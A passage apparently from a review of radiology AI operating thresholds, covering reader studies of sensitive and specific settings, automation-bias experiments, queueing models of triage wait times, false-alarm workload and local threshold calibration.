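Taib's group used a single setting, so their results don't show the effect of changing the threshold. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026) compared two settings in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. Their software, a research system at the University of Osaka, colours suspicious areas of a chest X-ray and gives each a confidence from 0 to 1. The sensitive setting had a threshold of 0.10 for every finding. For the specific setting, the researchers chose thresholds that roughly halved the number of false marks per image: 0.35 for lung opacities (nodules, masses and consolidations) and 0.25 for fluid around the lung and collapsed lung.

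Three residents and three board-certified radiologists read X-rays from 375 patients. In one session, they read each X-ray without AI and then again with the software at one setting. At least a month later, they did the same with the other setting. The order was random, and the readers didn't know which setting they had. The reference diagnosis came mainly from CT scans. The table gives sensitivity, then specificity, for lung opacities.

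| | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 97.1% / 39.0% | 92.8% / 54.7% |
| Radiologists before seeing the AI | 88.7% / 54.8% | 87.9% / 59.1% |
| Radiologists with the AI | 92.0% / 52.3% | 91.1% / 57.3% |

Comparing the last row across the two settings, Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the specific setting gave higher specificity (57.3% instead of 52.3%) without a significant loss of sensitivity. But most of that gap was there before the readers saw any AI output. Their unaided specificity was 59.1% in the sessions with the specific setting and 54.8% in the others. The threshold can't explain this earlier gap, and the readers and X-rays were the same in both, so it may reflect practice or ordinary day-to-day variation.

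The AI's effect was much smaller. It lowered specificity by 2.5 percentage points at the sensitive setting and 1.8 at the specific one. The difference between the settings is less than one point, or 11 readings out of 1,416, and could easily be due to chance. Sensitivity rose by 27 readings out of 834 at each setting.

In this study, the software flagged all 29 cases of collapsed lung at both settings, and the number of false flags differed by only one. Readers' sensitivity nevertheless improved significantly with the specific setting but not with the sensitive one. Because the flags were nearly identical, chance is a more likely explanation than the threshold.

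The experiment was also unlikely to detect the kind of harm that Taib's group found. Moving from the sensitive to the specific setting removed the flag from only 6 of the 139 patients with opacities. Even if the readers' detection rate for those six had dropped by 32 points, as it did for the mammograms, overall sensitivity would have fallen by 1.4 points. The lack of a significant loss is therefore weak evidence that a higher threshold is safe.

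There was more evidence on false flags. The sensitive setting flagged 37 more patients without opacities, which made 222 extra falsely flagged readings across six radiologists. After allowing for the difference between sessions, only about 11 of those readings, or 5%, became additional false positives. In many cases the flag couldn't add a false positive because the radiologist had already called the X-ray abnormal. The study design may also have limited the effect, since readers who form an opinion before seeing the AI's result are probably harder to sway.

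More experienced readers may have reacted differently to the two settings. The board-certified radiologists became significantly more sensitive only with the specific setting, whereas the residents improved with both. Tomiyama and colleagues suggest that the senior readers relied less on the AI at the sensitive setting because it produced so many flags. That would be a loss of compliance, as in the cockpit experiments, but the evidence comes from three people, and chance produced similar contrasts in the same data.

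For fluid around the lung, the readers' sensitivity and specificity both improved at both settings. At the sensitive setting, their sensitivity rose from 85.6% to 89.8% and their specificity from 85.4% to 88.5%. The AI alone was better than the unaided readers on both measures at either threshold, so it could help them at both. Most of the extra detections were small effusions. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same X-ray twice, but having a model with a better ROC curve seems to have helped these readers more than the choice of threshold did.

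### Experiments with deliberately wrong AI

Taib's group had to look for cases in which a real product failed, whereas earlier researchers produced the failures themselves. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

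| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA, the society that published the study. Even they gave the correct rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

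These are the largest effects in the literature on radiologists, but they don't translate directly into missed cancers. A reader who chose the neighbouring category counted as wrong, even if the difference would not have changed what happened to the patient. The software also suggested an answer for every mammogram, whereas a detection aid may leave one unmarked. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

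Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured the effects of false positives and false negatives separately. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI the first time. After that they saw sham AI results, which were wrong for 12 of the X-rays, with 8 false positives and 4 false negatives. Both kinds of error made the radiologists err more often, whereas readers in Taib's study coped well with false marks. However, four false negatives are too few to compare the two kinds of error fairly.

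Readers' experience may explain some of the disagreement about false positives. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The readers in Taib's study were mostly veterans, so trainees may not handle false marks as easily.

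Developers also can't assume that radiologists will filter out every kind of false positive at the same rate. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false positives caused by large benign calcium deposits and 46% of those caused by tiny ones, but only 21% of those caused by benign masses.

Heat maps may help some readers resist bad advice. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, junior readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of cases where researchers had tampered with the AI's advice, but in only 20.0% when the output came with an explanation. Senior readers still went wrong in about one tampered case in six.

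### Where radiologists look when the AI is mostly right

Studies that overload the AI with errors can show how readers fail, but not how they normally read. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues used largely accurate software. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without AI while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The AI marked and scored regions, and put each examination in a risk category, from low (no region scoring 40 or above) to very high (a region scoring 80 or above).

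The radiologists were better at telling women with cancer from women without it when they had the AI. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) adds that there was no evidence of a change in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. These results are compatible because the researchers measured overall accuracy across the whole ROC curve, and that accuracy can improve even when the change at any single recall threshold is too small to detect with 12 readers.

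With AI, the radiologists spent more time on areas with a lesion and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers believes that a low score reassured them and a high one made them look again. In one example of the benefit, seven of the 12 radiologists reading without AI recalled a woman who didn't have cancer, and the AI classified her examination as low risk.

The paper calls this a more efficient search, which is true when the AI is accurate, but a radiologist who looks less at the unmarked parts of the breast is also less likely to notice a cancer there. Depending on how accurate the marks are, the same habit could explain the good result in this study and at least some of the bad result in Taib's. Gommers acknowledges that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary recalls, but considers the risk fairly low because AI now performs as well as radiologists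 in several studies.

### Which error developers should avoid

Taib's group advises vendors to choose algorithms and thresholds that minimise false negatives, because readers can dismiss false positives. They add that this shouldn't increase the number of marks, since readers took longer on mammograms with more marks. Changing the threshold can't achieve both, because lowering it adds marks, and the software in the study already marked everything that scored 10 or more out of 100. The vendor needs a better algorithm to reduce misses without adding marks.

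In the cockpit experiments, false alarms did more damage than misses, which seems to support the opposite advice. But part of that damage was that people kept checking the gauge when they could have attended to something else, whereas radiologists are supposed to search the unmarked parts of the image. A few false marks could even protect patients whose cancers the AI misses, by keeping radiologists from assuming that unmarked areas are normal, although nobody has shown this in a reading room.

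A loss of compliance would be harmful in both settings, and the formula can be used to estimate how large a loss would cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. If readers again find 39% of the cancers without a mark and 90% of those with one, raising the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would lift their overall sensitivity from 84.9% to about 87.5%. That gain would disappear if the extra false marks made readers sceptical enough to accept only 87.3% of the correct marks instead of 90%. A hospital could easily fail to notice a drop of less than three percentage points. Radiologists rejected nearly every mark from the older detection aid mentioned earlier, so it isn't safe to assume that they will tolerate any number of false marks.

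False flags also matter more in screening than the reader studies suggest, because those studies contain so few healthy people. In a group of 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer, about 99 more healthy women would get a mark if the five-point gain in sensitivity lowered specificity by ten points. If 5% of those marks led to a recall, as the Osaka figures might suggest, there would be 5 more false recalls. On the assumptions above, the readers would find 0.2 more cancers, so there would be roughly 25 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, even though the readers dismissed 95% of the new false marks.

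These studies support favouring sensitivity for experienced readers, who seem to do worse with a missing mark than with a false one. The case is weaker for trainees, who readily followed false positives in the aneurysm study. The case for sensitivity also rests mainly on one experiment with 14 missed cancers. Of these studies, only the Osaka study varied the threshold of a radiology AI, and its two settings left too few opacities unflagged to test whether missing marks do more harm. A better experiment would use thresholds far enough apart to change the flag on many diseased scans, and would include enough healthy scans for readers to tire of false alarms.

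## How flags reorder the reading queue

Triage software gets some patients' scans read sooner by making other patients wait. It doesn't make the radiologist read faster, so each scan it moves forward delays every scan it overtakes, including scans showing disease that the software missed. The threshold determines how many scans move forward, and therefore how long the rest wait.

### A queue with two priority classes

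Suppose scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them in order of arrival, finishing each before starting the next. The load, *r*, is the share of time the radiologist spends reading. *W*0 is the average time a new scan waits for the reading in progress to end, counted as zero if the radiologist is idle.

A new scan also has to wait for the scans already in the queue. If the average wait is *W*, reading those scans takes *r* × *W* on average. So *W* = *W*0 + *r* × *W*, which gives:

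Wait without AI = *W*0 / (1 − *r*)

Triage splits the queue in two. A flagged scan waits only for the reading in progress and for the flagged scans ahead of it. If *r*1 is the load from flagged scans alone:

Wait if flagged = *W*0 / (1 − *r*1)

An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the queue, and also for every flagged scan that arrives in the meantime:

Wait if unflagged = *W*0 / [(1 − *r*1) × (1 − *r*)]

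These are standard results in queueing theory. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of them for any number of priority classes.

If a radiologist receives 10 scans an hour and needs an average of 4.8 minutes to read each one, *r* is 0.8. If reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short readings and a few long ones), *W*0 is 0.8 × 4.8, or 3.84 minutes. The table shows the average waits in minutes.

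| | No AI | 10% of scans flagged | 30% of scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | – | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Unflagged scans | 19.2 | 20.9 | 25.3 |
| All scans | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

The bottom row doesn't change because the radiologist reads the same scans in a different order. This holds as long as flagged and unflagged scans take equally long to read.

The delay to unflagged scans grows quickly with the radiologist's workload. If the same radiologist were busy 95% of the time, scans would wait about 91 minutes without AI. If AI flagged 30% of them, the unflagged ones would wait about 128 minutes.

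### What a more sensitive setting does to the waits

Diseased patients are in both groups. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, calculate their average wait from the software's sensitivity:

Average wait of diseased patients = *Se* × wait if flagged + (1 − *Se*) × wait if unflagged

In the example with 10% of scans flagged, diseased patients wait an average of 5.8 minutes if the software's sensitivity is 90%. But the one in ten whom the software misses wait 20.9 minutes, slightly longer than if the hospital had no AI. If a lower threshold raised the share of flagged scans to 30%, the software would miss fewer patients, but each missed patient would wait 25.3 minutes. The average wait for diseased patients would fall below 5.8 minutes only if sensitivity rose above about 96%.

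The table shows the same calculation for Aidoc's aortic dissection software, assuming the same radiologist, a prevalence of 2.5% and a queue containing only scans that the software analyses.

| Operating point | Scans flagged | Dissections missed, of 250 | Wait of each missed dissection | Average wait, all dissections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most specific | 4.4% | 34 | 19.9 min | 6.2 min |
| Default | 9.3% | 18 | 20.8 min | 5.4 min |
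| Most sensitive | 13.9% | 11 | 21.6 min | 5.1 min |

For patients with a dissection, the most sensitive setting is the best of these. It misses far fewer of them than the most specific setting does, and each patient it misses waits less than two minutes longer. The longer waits fall mainly on everyone else in the queue, including people with other urgent conditions that the software doesn't look for.

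### The claim that no case is deprioritised

Aidoc's software sends a pop-up but doesn't reorder the reading list. In the dissection summary published by the FDA, Aidoc states that the software doesn't remove scans from the first-in, first-out queue and doesn't "de-prioritize cases". But the pop-up saves time only if the radiologist opens the flagged scan early, which delays the scans that were ahead of it. The FDA lists this delay as one of the risks of triage software.

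As evidence of time savings, Aidoc reports that a notification arrives an average of 10.7 seconds after the process starts. That figure measures how long the software takes to raise an alert and doesn't show how long any patient waits for a radiologist.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* discusses a study by O'Neill and colleagues, who compared alerts with reordering the queue for head CT scans, using software that looked for bleeding inside the skull. Showing the software's results in a separate window or flagging the scan did not change waiting times for either flagged or unflagged scans. When the hospital moved flagged scans up the list, the average wait was 12.0 minutes for flagged scans and 15.5 minutes for unflagged scans, after adjustment for queue length.

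### QuCAD and its extension to several products

QuCAD, a model from Thompson's team at the FDA, estimates how much time a triage product would save at a particular hospital. It can include several radiologists, emergency scans that go ahead of all others, and different reading times for diseased and healthy scans. It assumes that a radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flagged one arrives and returns to it afterwards. In the example where 10% of scans are flagged, interrupting readings this way would cut the wait for flagged scans from 4.2 minutes to about 25 seconds and lengthen the wait for unflagged scans by less than half a minute.

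Thompson and colleagues modelled software with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity for a disease with 10% prevalence. For one radiologist with a load of 0.8 and ten-minute readings, the software shortened diseased patients' 40-minute wait by about 36 minutes. At a load of 0.3, it saved only a few minutes because there was hardly any queue. Savings were also smaller with two radiologists.

QuCAD can also show the effect of moving the threshold. The reading order doesn't change if the threshold is so high that the software flags nothing, or so low that it flags everything. The threshold that saves the most time is somewhere in between, and depends on the hospital as well as the product. The researchers translate minutes into outcomes using a stroke meta-analysis, in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes of earlier treatment. That conversion assumes that each minute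 saved in the reading queue brings treatment forward by a minute, which may not happen if the patient then waits for a bed or a surgeon.

QuCAD considers one product and one disease. Mastrianni's team, also at the FDA, extended it to several of each, since hospitals increasingly run more than one triage product. Their main example is a brain imaging service with three urgent conditions:

- large vessel occlusion, a blockage of a major brain artery
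- subdural haemorrhage, bleeding between the brain's outer coverings
- subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding into the space around the brain

One product looks for the first condition and another for the second, but none looks for the third. The researchers used the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products and assumed a 30-minute reading for every scan. With those figures, a load of 0.8 and no interruptions, the formulas above give these average waits:

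| Condition | No AI | Two triage products |
|---|---|---|
| Large vessel occlusion | 120 min | 38 min |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 120 min | 37 min |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 120 min | 140 min |

Studying either product only on its target disease would miss the 20-minute delay in the last row. Together, the two products put subdural haemorrhage ahead of subarachnoid haemorrhage, which Mastrianni and colleagues ranked as more urgent.

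The researchers also varied each product's operating point. With only the occlusion product installed, occlusion patients saved the most time at a false positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, subdural patients waited up to 15 minutes longer than without AI. At still lower thresholds, occlusion patients saved less time, and the delay for subdural patients grew to about 50 minutes.

With both products installed, each threshold affected the other product's patients. If the occlusion product's threshold was so high that it flagged nothing, patients with an occlusion waited longer than they would have without any AI, because scans flagged by the subdural product moved ahead of theirs. A very low threshold on the subdural product helped patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, because the software wrongly flagged many of their scans. A hospital therefore can't choose the best setting for one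 product without knowing the settings of the others.

The team checked its equations against computer simulations but had no hospital data with which to test the extended model.

### Predicted and measured times in Chicago

The original QuCAD has had one such test. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared its predictions with records of 11,252 scans from a University of Chicago hospital, taken before and after the hospital installed Aidoc's pulmonary embolism software. Turnaround time ran from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report. The table gives average turnaround times in minutes for patients with a clot.

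| | Before AI | After AI | Measured saving (95% interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

The rows differ because the load differs. A new scan of some kind arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes otherwise. At the measured reading times, those rates would keep three radiologists busy roughly 95% and 64% of the time.

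The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on an assumption about staffing. The department typically had three or four radiologists available, but the records didn't show the actual number, so the researchers used three for the main prediction. With four, the model would have predicted almost no saving in working hours. The researchers also excluded nearly a third of the original scans because the recorded report time came before the recorded end of the scan. Finally, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes at the hospital.

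The Chicago figures also suggest that unflagged scans needn't wait much longer. The radiologists read many kinds of scan, and the software analysed only a small share of them. Its flags would have covered about 0.5% of the whole queue, which by the formula lengthens the unflagged wait by about 1%. The delay for other patients depends on the share of the radiologist's whole list that is flagged, not on the alert rate among the scans that the software analyses. One product on a mixed list may therefore do little harm, while ten products, or one product on a list of only chest X-rays, could cause substantial delays.

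### Why some hospitals save time and others don't

Other hospitals have had mixed results with software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, according to several studies cited by Thompson and colleagues. Rothenberg's group saw average turnaround fall from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes, and Schmuelling's group found a saving of 7 minutes, but neither difference was statistically significant. For clots on scans taken for other reasons, Topff's group saw the median time fall from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes, while Savage's group found no significant change.

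Workload and staffing explain part of this. In *Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms*, Batra, Xi and Peshock (2023) studied reordering at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas when demand was growing and radiologists were in short supply. According to the journal abstract, which Aidoc reproduces on its website, the average wait for scans with a clot fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes. For scans ordered as routine, which have the most to gain because they start furthest back in the queue, it fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes during regular hours.

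In Ginat's *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021), radiologists opened flagged head CT scans significantly sooner than unflagged ones for inpatients and outpatients, but not for emergency patients. This may be because hospitals already tend to read emergency scans first, which leaves less room to move them up the queue.

Radiologists also have to follow the new order. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, evaluated Aidoc's haemorrhage software at a large trauma centre in Melbourne. The alerts appeared on separate computers in the reading rooms, not at each radiologist's workstation. Of 26 radiologists who answered a survey, nine never used the software. Emergency doctors could already tell the radiologists which patients to prioritise, and the radiologists said the software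 solved a problem they didn't have.

After the installation in Melbourne, average turnaround rose from 66.7 to 80.0 minutes for scans with a haemorrhage and from 90.9 to 133.2 minutes for scans without one. Although the formulas predict a delay for scans without a haemorrhage, a general slowdown in outpatient reporting is a more likely cause than the alerts. Most of the radiologists used the software rarely or not at all, and the largest increase was among outpatients without a haemorrhage, whose average went from 421 to 1,006 minutes.

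Studies disagree partly because they measure the benefit differently. In *Advanced machine learning in action* (2018), software reordered 347 head CT scans that doctors had marked as routine. The 94 it upgraded to urgent had a median wait of 19 minutes, compared with 512 for the rest. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* reports this as a reduction from 512 minutes to 19. But 512 minutes was the median wait for unflagged scans while the software was running. The upgrades may have lengthened that wait, and the comparison would count any such delay as time saved for flagged scans.

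The software's sensitivity was 70%, and 60 of the upgraded scans showed a haemorrhage, so about 26 patients with a haemorrhage must have stayed unflagged on the routine list.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, seems to contradict the idea that reordering the queue always makes some patients wait longer. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, and later reported the same X-rays in an order set by AI. Median turnaround fell from 563 to 19 minutes for critical X-rays and from 672 to 64 minutes for normal ones.

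Reordering can't produce that result on its own. In the second round, the software also drafted the reports, which cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to about 32 seconds. Faster reading reduces the workload and shortens everyone's wait, and Sridharan and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of reordering. The study measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, so its figures don't show how long patients waited after their X-rays. Sridharan and colleagues also warn that departments with fewer radiologists might leave normal and non-urgent X-rays until later.

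### A maximum wait for unflagged scans

A hospital can limit the harm from missed cases by setting a maximum wait, after which any scan goes to the front of the queue. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues tested this in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2020). Their simulation was based on arrival and reporting times at a university hospital in Hamburg. The software looked for eight findings and ranked the X-rays by urgency, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) first. They ran it at two operating points, then added a maximum wait to the one with higher specificity. The table gives turnaround times in minutes.

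| | Order of arrival | AI, more specific | AI, more sensitive | AI, more specific, with maximum wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, average | 80 | 36 | 37 | 39 |
| Pneumothorax, longest | 890 | 1,178 | 1,293 | 979 |
| Fluid around the lung, longest | 932 | 2,144 | 2,120 | 1,357 |
| Normal X-ray, average | 80 | 114 | 102 | 114 |

The software missed 18% of pneumothoraces at the more specific setting and 5% at the more sensitive one. But the maximum wait for a pneumothorax was longer at the sensitive setting, as expected if more false alarms push each missed case further back in the queue. This is only weak evidence for that explanation, because the maximum wait in a simulation of about a million X-rays depends on a few unlucky cases.

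Setting a maximum wait removed most of the extra delay from the longest pneumothorax wait and added only about three minutes to the average. The longest wait for fluid around the lung was still about seven hours longer than without AI, so the results don't quite support Baltruschat and colleagues' conclusion that their method keeps the longest waits as short as reading in order of arrival does.

The limit also can't be too short. In the example of 10 scans an hour, about one scan in 15 waits more than an hour even without AI, and more than a third wait over 20 minutes. A 60-minute limit would mostly affect scans that had waited unusually long. With a 20-minute limit, so many unflagged scans would go to the front that the flagged ones would lose much of their advantage.

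To choose a sensible limit, a department needs to know what share of its whole list the software flags, which diseases the software looks for, and whether the list reorders itself or someone has to act on alerts. It also needs to know the operating point, which determines how much disease remains among the unflagged scans. With Aidoc's dissection software at 2.5% prevalence, about 1 in 280 unflagged scans would show a dissection at the most specific setting, and about 1 in 780 at the most sensitive. A radiologist with a long queue of unflagged scans therefore has more reason to keep the limit short at the most specific setting.

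## False alarms, workload and local adjustment of thresholds

Triage software makes some patients wait longer, but every kind of flag also takes up a radiologist's time. Someone has to look at the flagged area, decide whether the software is right and, if in doubt, ask a colleague. The number of flags that turn out to be wrong is:

False flags = number of scans × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

As before, *p* is the prevalence and *Sp* is the specificity. When a disease is rare, the number of false alarms depends almost entirely on how many scans the hospital takes and how often the software flags a scan without the disease.

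### A brain haemorrhage tool in daily use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national teleradiology programme, in which radiologists read scans sent from distant hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports the programme's results with CINA, Avicenna.ai software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. The software analysed about 58,300 head CT scans in 14 months. The prevalence of bleeding was 2.7%, and the software's specificity was 92.1%. The formula gives about 4,480 false flags for those figures, and the actual count was 4,464. That is about ten false flags a day across the programme, compared with about three correct ones, for a PPV of 21.1%.

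| Scans | Number | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| No bleed, before AI | 49,007 | 8 min 25 s |
| No bleed, not flagged | 52,281 | 8 min 38 s |
| No bleed, falsely flagged | 4,464 | 9 min 40 s |
| Bleed, flagged | 1,192 | 13 min 34 s |
| Bleed, missed by the software | 384 | 14 min 23 s |

Falsely flagged scans took about a minute longer to read than other scans without a bleed, which adds up to 77 hours over the 14 months. Scans with bleeds that the software flagged took 49 seconds less to read than scans with bleeds it missed, or 16 hours less in total. Even if all 16 hours saved were due to the software, the false flags would have added nearly five times as much reading time.

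Neither comparison isolates the effect of the flags, though. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) report in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* that the false flags often came from image artefacts, calcifications, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. Scans like these probably take longer to read with or without a flag. The missed bleeds may also have been harder to see. And 77 hours is less than 1% of the time the radiologists spent on scans without a bleed.

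### What the radiologists thought of it

The radiologists' opinion was much worse than a 1% loss would suggest. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 teleradiologists who used the same software. The table shows how many agreed with some of the survey's 15 statements.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Agreed |
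|---|---|
| False alarms are rare enough to accept | 18.5% |
| The time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI has shortened my reading time | 10.8% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it contradicts me | 3.1% |
| I look less carefully after a negative result | 6.2% |
| We should keep using the AI | 29.2% |

One explanation is that radiologists judge the software by its flags, about four in five of which were wrong. Fewer than a third agreed that it correctly identifies most bleeds, although it had found 76% of them in the earlier study, so the false alarms may also have lowered their opinion of its sensitivity.

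Reading times also leave out part of the burden of false alarms. Nearly a third of the radiologists said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, and a few mentioned extra consultations. Asking a neuroradiologist about a doubtful flag uses both doctors' time. That might be why 12 of the 23 neuroradiologists thought the false alarms outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists, although the groups are small. Seven respondents complained that the result sometimes arrived late or not at all.

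The low trust in contradictory results matters because the software can only catch a missed bleed by contradicting the radiologist. But a radiologist who doesn't trust a flag might still look at the scan again, and the survey didn't cover that.

### Why the 6.2% can't measure lost vigilance

Only four of the 65 radiologists admitted to looking less carefully when the software found nothing, but automation bias may be more common than their answers suggest. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that people may give the professionally acceptable answer to such a question. Radiologists may also be unaware that they look less carefully. In the mammography experiment by Taib's group, readers moved their eyes only about 6% less often when the AI missed a cancer, a change they would be unlikely to notice. And once the software runs on every scan, the "usual" level of care that radiologists compare themselves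 with is already their level with AI.

Even if radiologists answered honestly, their answers would show how many of them read unflagged scans less carefully, but not how many bleeds they missed as a result. Four radiologists who skim every unflagged scan could do more harm than 40 who read them slightly less carefully.

The earlier study can't settle the question either. Radiologists spent slightly longer on unflagged scans than they had on scans without a bleed before the AI arrived, which is mild evidence against careless reading. But the study treated the radiologist's report as the truth, so if the software and the radiologist both missed a bleed, the scan counted as having no bleed. The study therefore couldn't detect the error that automation bias would cause. To measure it, researchers would have to give radiologists the same scans with and without the AI, or have experts reread a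 sample of unflagged scans from before and after the installation. The second approach would require rereading many scans, because only about 1 in 137 unflagged scans had a bleed that the radiologist reported.

Del Gaizo and colleagues conclude that such software needs better specificity. A higher threshold would raise specificity, but the software already missed one bleed in four and would then miss more. False flags would have to fall by nearly three-quarters for half of all flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, and that takes a better algorithm. In other cases, a different threshold helps, and several groups have tried to find it using their own scans.

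### A one-for-one rule in Munich

Rudolph and colleagues, whose chest X-ray results appeared in the first section, worked out a method that requires little expert reading:

1. They ran the software on 563 X-rays chosen to include plenty of disease, which six radiologists had read. This gave the sensitivity at each threshold.
2. They ran it on 15,786 routine X-rays, a full year's worth from one hospital. Nobody had to read these, because the alert rate depends only on the scores.
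3. They lowered the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would have added more than one point to the alert rate.

They did this separately for inpatients and outpatients. They regard the resulting setting as the most sensitive that could be justified, so a hospital might reasonably choose a less sensitive one. The table compares their setting with the vendor's default. The first two columns of results come from 400 of the routine X-rays, which another radiologist read as a check.

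| Finding and patients | Sensitivity, default → rule | Specificity, default → rule | Alert rate, default → rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, inpatients | 76.3% → 93.5% | 88.8% → 66.4% | 40.6% → 59.1% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 58.6% → 82.8% | 85.2% → 58.5% | 33.8% → 56.8% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 53.2% → 97.9% | 86.9% → 29.4% | 18.2% → 69.9% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 90.9% → 90.9% | 68.3% → 82.0% | 38.7% → 22.0% |
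| Nodules, outpatients | 81.3% → 93.8% | 77.7% → 32.6% | 26.9% → 65.4% |

The rule worked best for nodules in inpatients, where it raised the threshold. This removed about 2,000 flags a year with no loss of sensitivity, although the check included only 11 nodules. For consolidation in outpatients, the rule would flag 70% of X-rays for a finding that about 24% of patients have.

The rule maximises Youden's J, using the false positive rate of the hospital's own patients. Rudolph and colleagues present it as an improvement on J because it takes prevalence into account, but the prevalence cancels out. The alert rate is *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*), where *p* is the prevalence, so one more point of sensitivity adds *p* points through the first term. The total rises by exactly one point if the second term adds the remaining 1 − *p*, which happens when the false positive rate also rises by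 one point. At that threshold the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which is where J peaks. Using the hospital's own patients is a real advantage, since a healthy outpatient and an inpatient with old scars and a pacemaker can score very differently.

The equivalence holds only if the sensitivity from the 563 chosen X-rays carries over to routine patients, and apparently it didn't carry over well. The rule produced eight settings, one for each of four findings in two groups of patients, and only two of them had a higher J than the default in the check. This is probably because the researchers counted a finding as present in the chosen X-rays even if a reader had called it unlikely, and detecting such faint signs takes a very low threshold. A hospital that copies the method should have a radiologist read a sample of its own scans before it puts any new setting into use.

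### Choosing by the cost of a miss, or by capacity

A hospital can also choose a threshold based on what happens to patients the AI doesn't flag. In Singapore, CHI's *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025) describes clinics where family doctors use AI to review patients before a radiologist's report is ready. A missed finding there could mean a patient goes home untreated. Sim and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds for a workflow of this kind on 816 chest X-rays. Lowering the threshold from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 raised sensitivity from 87.3% to 93.2%, with a specificity of 71.7%. The researchers accepted the extra false alarms because they prioritised safety.

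The published figures imply that about half of those X-rays were abnormal and that specificity at the default threshold was about 85%. In this sample, the lower threshold therefore added two or three false flags for each extra abnormal X-ray it caught. In a clinic where one X-ray in ten is abnormal, it would add about 20. The lower threshold might still be right, but the clinic should decide using its own prevalence.

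Tuberculosis programmes have gone furthest in setting thresholds locally. In *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026), the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières describes how it screened people in a crowded district of Manila. The software, CAD4TB, scores each chest X-ray, and people who score above the threshold give a sputum sample for testing. Radiologists had been referring 35% of people, so the team began with a threshold of 25, which matched that rate. Two weeks later, referrals had reached 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. After another eight months, the team raised it to 32, partly because of staff feedback about the workload.

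| | Threshold 28 | Threshold 32 |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 32.6% | Under 25% |
| People screened who tested positive | 4.9% | 4.2% |

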